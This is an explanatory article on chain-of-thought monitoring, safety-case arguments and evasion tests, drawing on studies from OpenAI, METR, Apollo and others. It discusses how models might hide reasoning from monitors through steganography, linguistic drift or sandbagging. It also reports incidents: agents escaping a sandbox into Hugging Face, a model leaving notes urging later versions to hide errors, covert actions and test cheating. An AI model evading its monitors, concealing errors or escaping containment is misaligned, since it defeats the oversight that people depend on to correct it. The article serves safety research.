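# What Chain-of-Thought Evasion Tests Can Show About Whether an AI Model Is Adequately Monitored

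## What are chain-of-thought monitoring and safety cases?

Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking an AI model's chain of thought (CoT), the text it writes for itself before it answers or acts, for signs of misbehaviour. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. CoT monitoring can support a safety case when a developer argues that a model is safe to deploy partly because a monitor reads its reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company now monitors its frontier models in most of the settings where staff or customers use them, and that it has also introduced safety cases.

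### Why models write their reasoning down

People first got chains of thought from ordinary chat models by asking them to "think step by step". A reasoning model has been trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers. During that training, the model attempts many problems and the developer rewards good final results. In the plain version of this method, the reward is not based on the chain of thought. Training therefore favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a rewarded answer, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains, and puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. The reasoning can then contain things that the final answer would leave out, such as a plan to cheat.

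The text is also useful to the model because of how the model is built. Nearly all frontier models use the Transformer architecture, in which the computation for each token (a word or part of a word) runs once through a fixed stack of layers. Results from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then takes it as input. A calculation with more sequential steps than the stack allows therefore has to pass through the written text at some point. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many laboratories, describes the chain of thought as working memory.

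They distinguish cases where a model needs to write down its reasoning from cases where it only tends to. The need comes from the architecture, and would go away in designs that carry long reasoning in internal states. The tendency could change with further training. Even when a hard task forces a model to write down some of its reasoning, the text may leave out the incriminating part or use words that a human wouldn't understand.

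### Monitors

A CoT monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case to a person. An action-only monitor reads the model's commands to software tools, the results of those commands and the model's final answer, but not its chain of thought.

Suppose a coding model makes a set of failing tests pass. A monitor that sees only the model's actions has to work out from the code whether the change is a real repair or a trick. The chain of thought may show which it is. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reproduces a run in which the model wrote that its planned change to the clock function was "arguably cheating". In the study's tests on the reasoning models of late 2025, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought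 did much better than one that saw only the actions, and a monitor that saw both generally did best. Uplift is the gain in detection when a monitor sees the chain of thought as well as the actions.

In a short history of the field, Stanford AI Lab traces the first demonstration of chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring to November 2023, when Naihin and colleagues monitored the written "thoughts" and actions of AutoGPT, an early software agent. Interest grew rapidly only after OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. The phrase "CoT monitoring" dates from 2025, and industrial use followed about a year later.

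### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

It is easy to run together three properties of a chain of thought:

- **Legibility** is how easily a human can read and follow it.
- **Faithfulness** is how far it reflects the computation that produced the answer.
- **Monitorability** is how reliably a monitor can identify a property of the model's behaviour, such as intent to cheat, from what the monitor sees.

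METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates the difference between legibility, faithfulness and monitorability with an invented example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. A model is given a maths problem too hard for it, along with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". After failing to solve the problem, it writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, which is 16. It does some more work on the real problem, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. This reasoning is legible because anyone can follow it. It is unfaithful, at least on a strict definition, because there was no dream and the text never mentions the clue. But the misbehaviour is still monitorable, because the arithmetic has nothing to do with the maths problem, which gives a monitor reading it good reason to flag the run.

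An August 2025 experiment by METR suggests that the example is not a one-off. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen models hard maths problems together with clues of varying difficulty. Using a clue stood in for reasoning that an overseer would want to catch. A detector built on OpenAI's o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly passed 96.2% of those that did not. The catch rate was still about 99% for clues so simple that the models could understand them without writing anything. The setting is narrow, and METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues at all, so the percentages do not transfer to sabotage or fraud. They do show that a chain of thought can be very informative even when it omits or misstates part of the model's reasoning.

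A model's output can also be faithful but not monitorable. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is perfectly faithful but in French, which its monitor cannot process. Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, so a score for one pair may not hold if the developer changes either.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, report some experimental evidence for the distinction between faithfulness and monitorability. They had open-weight models analyse code for security flaws. When they removed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw from one of the models, DeepSeek-14B, 15 of 59 verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed randomly chosen signals. This is partial evidence that the signal behind the stated reasoning contributed to the answer. But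 a jury of three OpenAI models, which saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference solution, gave exactly the right grade to only 42% of that model's analyses. Always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. The jury was judging technical correctness, which is probably harder to spot than an open plan to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about misbehaviour monitors but decent evidence against inferring monitorability from signs of faithfulness.

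The three properties also differ in how easy they are to measure. Faithfulness is the hardest, because researchers cannot yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process and so have nothing to compare the chain of thought against. They use behavioural proxies instead. For instance, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures how much the chain of thought helps a predictor guess the model's answer to a slightly altered question.

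Legibility is much easier. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asked a language model to grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility, and separately for coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. On difficult questions the models had answered correctly, the average legibility score ranged from 97% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to over 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models. However, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define legibility differently in their evaluations.

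### Scoring a monitor

To score a monitor, testers need runs where they know, independently of the monitor, what it should report. In one of several methods, Guan and colleagues set coding tasks that are impossible as stated, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated. In another, they compare the model's answers with and without an addition to the prompt, such as a hint, to measure how often the addition changes the answer.

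Two rates then describe the monitor. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of misbehaving runs that it flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean runs that it leaves alone. The score that Guan and colleagues use, g-mean², is the product of the two:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

If a monitor flags 90 of 100 misbehaving runs and wrongly flags 20 of 100 clean ones, its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.9 and its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.8. Its score is the product of the two, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0 because it passes no clean runs, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. Flagging runs by coin toss gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the baseline for judging a reported score.

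Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here because it depends on how often a model misbehaves, which varies between models. If only 1 run in 100 involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The TPR is calculated only from runs with misbehavior and the TNR only from runs without it, so their product does not change just because one model cheats more often than another.

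The product hides the balance between missed misbehaviour and false alarms. A monitor with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9 also scores 0.72, but it misses twice as much misbehaviour as the monitor in the example above. Guan and colleagues say that the TPR matters most for safety-critical uses, so long as false alarms stay manageable. In one family of their tests, which checks whether a monitor can tell how a model solved a maths or physics problem, they found no sound way to define a clean run, so they set the TNR to 1 and the product is just the TPR. A g-mean² figure is therefore far more useful when reported with the TPR and TNR. Outside researchers can now compute it themselves, since Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code in April.

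### Safety cases

A developer would use a safety case to explain how much a piece of evidence, such as a monitorability score, shows about whether a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components. The scope defines the system and the setting in which the argument holds. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, for example a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments are the reasons the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports those arguments. The developer has the burden of proof, so reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise. A list of passed tests is not a safety case, because it lacks an argument for why passing them implies an acceptable level of risk.

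Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965. They spread through transport, energy, defence and aviation after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older approach, in which engineers followed fixed design rules. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether they do, and that critics have long said they create false assurance.

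For AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into categories that later work has largely kept. Three are in common use:

- **Inability**: the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A red team (people whose job is to find ways to cause the harm) designs stand-in tasks, and the model fails them even after training aimed at making it succeed.
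- **Control**: the model could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it. This argument assumes that the model may try its best available strategy, and claims that the safeguards would still hold.
- **Trustworthiness**: the model could cause the harm but reliably will not. The developer has to show that good behaviour in testing will continue in deployment, and that the model is not simply waiting for a better opportunity.

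Clymer and colleagues add deference, where humans rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers, for systems much more powerful than those of 2024. Inability and control arguments both work only while the model's capabilities stay below some level, so *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both will eventually fail. Safety cases would then have to rely on trustworthiness.

Specialists in safety engineering question whether AI developers have adopted the method of safety cases along with the name. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that engineers in nuclear power or aerospace start a safety case with the design and revise it until they retire the system, so that it records which hazards they found and what they changed in response. They argue that developers start most AI safety cases when the model is finished and use them to try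 to justify releasing it. They point out that a plane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash.

This criticism is fair, and it applies quite strongly to tests of monitorability, which developers often run on a finished model. Whether a chain of thought is worth reading depends heavily on earlier choices, such as whether training rewarded reasoning that looks harmless. A test at the end may detect the damage from those choices, but it is a poor substitute for a record of them. However, aerospace engineers understand why their design decisions make an aircraft safer, and AI developers mostly lack that kind of theory, so they will have to rely more on testing for now. Feakins and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. In September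 2026, OpenAI also called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### Evasion tests

Legibility grades and most monitorability scores describe what a model does by default, when nothing pushes it to conceal its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues state that their measure does not replace stress-testing against models that deliberately avoid detection. Evasion tests provide this stress-testing. Testers tell, train or otherwise motivate a model to avoid detection, give it some misbehaviour to carry out, and count how often it succeeds without the monitor flagging it. A model that escapes notice by abandoning the task does not count as having evaded the monitor.

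METR included a modest version in its clue experiment. Specialists from Gray Swan spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make the models' use of clues harder to detect, and Gray Swan also hosted an open competition to find such prompts. METR judged that its main results held up against modest efforts of this kind. That finding covers a few models from 2025, one detector, maths problems and a limited amount of effort. A developer who deploys a model has a different monitor, far more varied tasks and no experimenter who knows the right answer. The model may have no instruction to hide anything, or may have its own reasons to do so. An evasion test alone therefore cannot establish what its result implies about a deployed model.

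## Which step of a safety case does an evasion test bear on?

The claim that monitoring keeps a model safe depends on several conditions all being true, and an evasion test checks only some of them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, October 2025) sets out much of the full argument. Schulz observes that developers had mostly relied on inability arguments, which hold that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, and that these were getting harder to make. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level because of its growing capabilities in areas related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had given GPT-5 monitors that screen its output for dangerous biological and chemical information. A developer who can no longer make an inability argument needs a different one, and Schulz asks whether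 reading the chain of thought could supply it.

### A safety case in two parts

The simplest version would be to read the chain of thought, find no dangerous thoughts in it, and conclude that the model has none. Schulz rejects this, because a chain of thought can leave out the considerations that settled the answer, or justify after the fact an answer that the model reached in some other way. He relies instead on a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, separate from their work on legibility grades, which distinguishes reasoning that a model has to write down to get a result from reasoning that merely rationalises it. Models of the time reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text to do the task. So Schulz splits the safety case into two claims:

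- Without its chain of thought, the model lacks the capability to cause the harm.
- If the chain of thought gives the model a dangerous capability, a monitor reading it can detect the model using that capability.

The claim about the model without its chain of thought is an ordinary inability argument. Schulz expects it to hold for tasks such as building a bioweapon or escaping from a server, which a model probably can't do in one pass through its layers. A model attempting them would have to write out some of its reasoning, which a monitor could then read.

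The developer only has to show that the model cannot reason through the dangerous task without the monitor noticing, which requires much less than a fully faithful chain of thought. The argument still holds if the model pads its chain of thought with irrelevant reasoning or leaves some of its reasoning about harmless matters unwritten.

Schulz's worked example is self-exfiltration, where a model copies itself out of its developer's control, and he stresses that ruling out one dangerous act does not make a complete safety case. If some route to catastrophe involves no reasoning that a monitor could catch, the developer needs a separate argument for that route. This limitation matters for AI agents with broad permissions, because some very damaging actions, like deleting a production database, take a single command and hardly any thought.

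Schulz thinks the two-part case could serve either a control argument or a trustworthiness argument. In a control argument, the monitor runs during deployment and stops the model if it starts reasoning towards the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, red teams test the model before release and read its reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If they find none, the developer uses that as evidence that the model can be trusted. A widely deployed model produces far too much text for people to read, so another AI model has to do nearly all of the monitoring, whereas before release people can read much of it themselves. Reasoning that a human expert can follow but an AI monitor can't might therefore support a trustworthiness argument but be useless for control.

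He names two threats. One is neuralese, where a model passes its internal activations back into itself instead of writing text. The other is encoded reasoning, where the model still uses the text to think but a reader can't tell what it is thinking about. Schulz divides encoded reasoning into three forms, which he believes cover all the possibilities:

- In linguistic drift, the model develops its own vocabulary or way of writing. He cites OpenAI's o3, whose chain of thought already used some words in non-standard ways that were hard to interpret.
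- In steganography, the text reads normally and the model hides further meaning inside it.
- In alien reasoning, the model thinks in concepts that humans don't have, so the text is like an advanced proof to someone with no mathematics.

Linguistic drift is the least worrying of these for monitoring, because the text looks odd and a developer can flag unreadable reasoning. Steganographic reasoning looks like ordinary text, so it can't be flagged this way.

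Several of the causes that Schulz lists involve no intent by the model. Reasoning could become less readable through long training that never rewards readability, or through penalties on length, which developers have good commercial reasons to impose. Training against a monitor is the most direct cause, but merely using one also creates some pressure, because a developer who fixes the problems it finds is left with those it misses. When Schulz wrote, no one had shown a model encoding its reasoning to a significant degree without being instructed or trained to.

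### The five premises

Schulz's two claims leave some steps implicit, such as what happens after the monitor raises a flag. Written out in full, the argument that CoT monitoring adequately protects against a given harm has five premises:

1. Need: the model has to write down reasoning in order to cause the harm.
2. Readability: the relevant reasoning appears in the chain of thought in readable form.
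3. Detection: the monitor flags it.
4. Response: a flag leads to a response in time to prevent the harm.
5. Test difficulty: the conditions in which the developer tested all this were at least as hard as those of deployment.

The premises about need, readability, detection and response describe a chain of events in the deployed system, and the argument fails if any of them is false. The premise about test difficulty concerns the developer's evidence. Without it, good test results for the other four don't show that they hold in deployment.

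| Premise | What would support it | What would defeat it | Bearing of an evasion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Need | The model fails at the harmful task when testers stop it from writing any reasoning | It succeeds without writing | Indirect at most |
| 2. Readability | A model that tries hard to hide its plan still reveals it in the text | The model carries out the plan and a careful reader finds no trace of it | Direct |
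| 3. Detection | High true positive and true negative rates for the monitor that the developer will deploy | The monitor passes text in which a person can see the plan | Direct |
| 4. Response | Timed drills, and replays of real incidents | Alerts that come after the damage, or that nobody acts on | None |
| 5. Test difficulty | Signs that deployment gives the model no more help, opportunity or motive to hide than the tests did | Failures in real use that the tests missed, or behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test | Partial |

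Schulz proposes testing whether a model needs written reasoning for dangerous tasks by running a developer's usual dangerous-capability tests while preventing the model from reasoning in text. Testers will overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning if they block its chain of thought but let it work through the problem in its answer. They will underestimate the model if they fail to bring out everything it can do silently, perhaps because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Underestimating the model is more dangerous because it makes the premise that the model needs written reasoning look sound when it isn't. A change of architecture could also remove that need altogether.

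An evasion test bears directly on readability and detection, but it usually combines them into one number. Suppose a model completes a forbidden task 100 times while trying to avoid notice, and the monitor flags 90 of the runs. In six of the ten misses, a person can read the plan in the chain of thought. Those are failures of detection, and a better monitor might fix them. In the other four, the text contains no trace of a plan. Either the model hid its reasoning, which is a failure of readability, or it never needed to write any, which is a failure of need. Running those tasks again with no chain of thought would help distinguish these cases. The three failures call for different remedies, but a 90% catch rate doesn't separate them. The rate alone also doesn't show how precisely the test estimated the frequency of misses, which depends on the number of attempts.

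A record of what training rewarded is also evidence on readability, and a developer needs no evasion test to produce it.

An evasion test doesn't bear on the response premise, because the test ends once the monitor has flagged the run or passed it. What happens next depends on staffing, alert systems and whether anyone has the authority to stop the model. Suppose that a monitor flags 95% of harmful attempts and the people on duty stop 80% of the flagged attempts in time. Then the safeguard stops 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of attempts. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 80%. Evidence about the response has to come from other sources. For instance, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging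 Face, to see when its expanded monitoring would have raised an alert.

An evasion test only partly supports the premise about test difficulty. Testers can tell the model to hide its reasoning and describe the monitor to it. Few deployed models get both kinds of help, so the test can be harder for the monitor than deployment is likely to be in that respect. But deployment can be harder in other ways, with longer tasks, more tools and far more attempts, and the test result doesn't show whether it is.

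Safety engineers handle this problem by limiting the claim. As Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, they argue for a system's safety only under stated environmental conditions, called the operational design domain, and usually only for intended use. That works well for a machine with a narrow job, but it is much less clear how a developer would state the conditions for a general-purpose agent that customers can use for almost any task. Intended use is also a poor restriction when the worry is that the model itself may act as an adversary.

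OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that staff with limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. These evaluations were not evasion tests, but evasion tests have the same limitation, since a developer can only test for hiding in the situations it thinks of.

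Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception, studied this in 2025. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed its remarks about being tested from its chain of thought, and fewer when they added such remarks, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. In a test of what a model does unprompted, this effect would make the model look better behaved than it is. In a test where the model is instructed to evade, the corresponding risk is sandbagging, as the model could pretend that it can't hide its reasoning. Schulz warns that a model might do this even when testers train it to evade, by avoiding the actions that the training would reinforce. He considers sandbagging a potentially critical weakness in this part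 of the safety case, and in 2025 no experiments had validated the proposed remedies.

### Instructed, trained and unprompted evasion

Researchers report results from three different kinds of experiment as findings about evasion. In the first, testers instruct the model to avoid the monitor, which measures capability, or whether the model can hide things if it tries. In the second, they reward the model during training for escaping the monitor, which shows what optimisation can produce. In the third, they look for concealment that nobody asked for, which measures propensity, or how inclined the model is to hide things of its own accord.

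The Emmons study that Schulz builds on included both instructed and trained evasion. Models evaded the monitor more successfully when testers gave them more help, and with enough reinforcement learning against the monitor, they evaded it completely. Schulz also cites work by Baker and colleagues, in which training against a CoT monitor suppressed some of the unwanted behaviour but could also teach models to stop mentioning it while they carried on doing it. This result is important because a developer who penalises bad thoughts in the hope of a better-behaved model could produce the same outcome by accident.

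Evidence on propensity, by contrast, includes OpenAI's 2025 study with Apollo, which measured how often models took covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports rates of 13% for o3 and 8.7% for o4-mini, which fell to 0.4% and 0.3% after the researchers trained the models to reason about a set of rules against such behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, began leaving notes during training that advised later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to an OpenAI disclosure reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Concealment from users is a bad sign, but neither case necessarily involved hiding anything from a CoT monitor, because a model can mislead a user while its chain of thought plainly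 shows the deception.

A control argument depends on whether the model could get past the monitor if it tried, so it requires evidence on instructed and trained evasion. A record of good behaviour doesn't show whether it could. Evidence on propensity is needed for a trustworthiness argument, which depends on the model not trying.

A model might evade its monitor in 40% of runs when told to, yet never have concealed anything in a very large amount of ordinary use. A control argument that relies on the monitor fails for this model, but a trustworthiness argument may still hold. Another model might often try to hide what it is doing and do it very badly. The monitor could support a control argument for that model, at least until the model gets better at hiding, but nobody should call it trustworthy. A developer therefore can't show that a model is under control by citing a low rate of unprompted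 concealment.

For a control argument, Schulz says testers must give the model every kind of help that a prompt can provide before they conclude that it can't evade the monitor. If any prompt enables evasion, he says, the developer must assume that the model has the capability, because a widely deployed model will probably come across descriptions of how to hide reasoning, including the research papers on the subject. This standard may be too strict for a developer with other safeguards behind the monitor, particularly if the only prompt that works took specialists weeks to find and works against one monitor. But Schulz is broadly right, because a control argument is supposed to hold in the worst case, which a test with a weak prompt doesn't measure.

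Results from trained evasion are harder to use. We already know that reinforcement learning can produce a model that evades its monitor, so another example does not by itself defeat a control argument for a different model. Its relevance depends on how much optimisation pressure the evasion took and whether the deployed model was trained under comparable pressure. Schulz regards a rigorous comparison of the two as an open problem. Until it is solved, a developer with good records of what training rewarded is much better placed to argue that the pressure on its model was low.

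Propensity is also hard to measure, because researchers often detect concealment by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that the results of its study with Apollo depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. If a model could hide its reasoning during red teaming, a clean record would be weak evidence of good intentions, so a trustworthiness argument of this kind can't ignore capability. But Schulz sets a looser requirement for it than for a control argument, because the monitoring only has to work during red teaming, where developers can keep descriptions of evasion out of the model's data or make sure the monitor has the same information as the model.

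An assessment that began as a pilot in late 2026 separates these questions in a similar way. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, one of them Apollo, which will place a team of six inside the company for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
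- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about training concerns the optimisation pressure Schulz worries about, and the claims about red teaming and internal use concern propensity. Detectability covers the premises of readability and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore have to take some of the reasoning on trust, which is a problem for a safety case, since its purpose is to argue from evidence to a conclusion.

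### OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI published it on 28 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving its agents. The guidelines on what a safety case for training should contain give technical roles to alignment, containment and monitoring.

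Alignment is meant to make bad behaviour less likely. OpenAI calls it the first line of defence, The Indian Express reports, and recommends that developers clean up their training data and tune their automated graders so that models don't earn rewards for exploiting flaws in a task. Containment limits what a model can reach if it misbehaves anyway. OpenAI also asks developers to attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models train) using versions of the model taken from the training run, and to close the gaps they find. Monitoring then has to catch any misbehaviour that still occurs. OpenAI wants live monitors with high recall (the true positive rate) and an alert system that can call a person and pause the run automatically. The run would pause if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿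 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

Several of these measures correspond closely to premises of the monitoring argument. High recall concerns detection, and the automatic pause concerns response. OpenAI also wants to hide the chain of thought from automated graders, which protects its readability. On test difficulty, under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. According to thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also include worst-case stress tests. An evasion test would fit under that heading as one item among many.

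The guidelines would also let each of several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, veto a run. Those in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These rules are an attempt to deal with the fact that the people best placed to write the safety case are usually the ones who most want the training to continue.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, which limits what they can contribute to a claim that a deployed model is adequately monitored. During training, the developer controls the environment, owns the monitor and can stop the run without affecting anyone else. It has less of each advantage in a customer's deployment. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI says that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain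 of a model's alignment, and that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access. If so, evidence about instructed evasion should count most in the safety case for training, and evidence about propensity should count for more in the case for deployment. Developers would need both kinds of evidence, and a strong result in one would not justify a gap in the other.

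OpenAI acknowledges that full safety cases remain an aspiration, and attributes the difficulty to the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability. thezvi welcomes the list and thinks it would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants a model's attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it or the model calls it off for strategic reasons. This would clearly help anyone arguing that a model is trustworthy. An attempt that the sandbox blocks shows that containment worked, but it is also direct evidence of the model's propensity to misbehave, which a developer will lose by recording only the harm that occurred.

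Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He thinks companies under pressure to continue would rely on unprincipled judgements instead, and auditors' approval would make dangerous development look respectable. He mainly objects to a policy of letting development continue until a safety case fails, and he still wants developers to assess risk. The monitoring argument partly supports his view, because its weakest premise, that tests are at least as hard as deployment, is also the one that developers have the least settled method for establishing.

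The question is becoming more pressing because OpenAI's leaders have proposed common industry limits on how far AI systems may exceed human capabilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published in December by the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that the leaders suggested focusing the criteria for the first limit on monitorability, because the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Under such a rule, a developer could pass with a test in which the model had no reason to hide anything, unless the criteria also specified how hard the model had to try to hide something.

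## What does it show when a model fails to evade a monitor?

Three sets of results published between July 2025 and March 2026 made CoT monitoring look fairly dependable. Models were mostly easy to monitor, and they were bad at controlling their written reasoning even when asked to. These results are good evidence about the models of that time, but a control argument depends on what a model could do if it tried. It therefore has to show that the model can't evade the monitor, which is a stronger claim than that it didn't.

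### Tasks that need written reasoning

Schulz builds his safety case on Emmons and colleagues' *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025). That paper responded to experiments in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. Models often followed the hint, even a wrong one, without mentioning it in their chain of thought. If models leave out something that simple, it isn't obvious that their chain of thought would reveal a plot.

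Emmons and colleagues replied that the models in those experiments could reach their answers without writing anything. Arav Dhoot explains in a 2026 replication of their work that the text was therefore rationalisation rather than computation. A model can follow a simple hint silently because it only has to repeat an answer. Emmons and colleagues therefore also tried complex hints, which a model had to work out. Their Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. With complex hints, the models chose the hinted answer hardly more often than with no hint, and when they did use the hint, they reasoned about it openly.

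The same study included an evasion test, in which a model had to hide its reasoning about a second subject from a monitor. According to METR (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do this without a significant loss of accuracy. The paper came without source code, so METR had to rebuild the experiment, and it found that Claude and GPT models struggled too. Monitoring was also far easier when a model's reasoning mode was on.

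Dhoot repeated the hint experiment on 11 models from six families and found that the original result wasn't limited to Gemini. He used only questions that a model answered correctly at least half the time, since a model that doesn't know the answer may pick the hinted option by luck. With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted answer more often than it did with no hint, by between 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b) and 38 points (GPT-5.5). With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B.

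Dhoot then measured how much models need written reasoning by comparing their accuracy on a range of puzzles when they could write a chain of thought and when they had to answer immediately. Most models needed written reasoning for multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A safety case that relies on a model needing written reasoning therefore covers only the model and kind of task tested, and the developer has to repeat the measurement for each new model.

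The models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they could have followed a hint silently. On these puzzles, every model mentioned the hint in at least 70% of the runs where it followed it. This is encouraging, but the models tended to write out their reasoning without needing to, and Dhoot warns that this tendency could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

### Monitoring when nothing pushes the model to hide

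Guan and colleagues published their study in December 2025. It measures how well monitors do by default, using 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. OpenAI sorts the evaluations into three types:

- In an **intervention** test, researchers change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- In a **process** test, the model solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions. Human experts list these in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
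- In an **outcome-property** test, researchers can reliably check something about the result, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI concluded that most frontier reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". However, monitorability was very low on a test of sycophancy, meaning excessive eagerness to please the user.

Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning didn't obviously make models harder to monitor. Over two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. But two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI doesn't rule out that much larger runs could reduce monitorability.

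Larger models may be harder to monitor because they do more computation for each token, so more of their reasoning can take place before they write anything down. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A small model that thought for longer could roughly match a larger one that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra cost of using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". Developers could choose to accept that cost for easier monitoring, though OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them was well off the trend.

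OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything sketchy. In these tests, the questions made monitoring easier, mainly because the models were more candid in their new chains of thought than in their answers.

OpenAI lists limited realism and evaluation awareness among the tests' weaknesses. Testing whether a monitor catches misbehaviour also requires examples of misbehaviour, which become rarer as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that the true positive rate in a test of scheming is based on relatively few positive cases.

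### Models that try to control their reasoning

The March 2026 study measured CoT controllability by asking models to change how they reason. Its test suite, CoT-Control, described in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain relevant words or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

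The researchers tested 13 reasoning models. OpenAI reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for the frontier models of the time, while The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, got that score, which probably explains why the figures differ.

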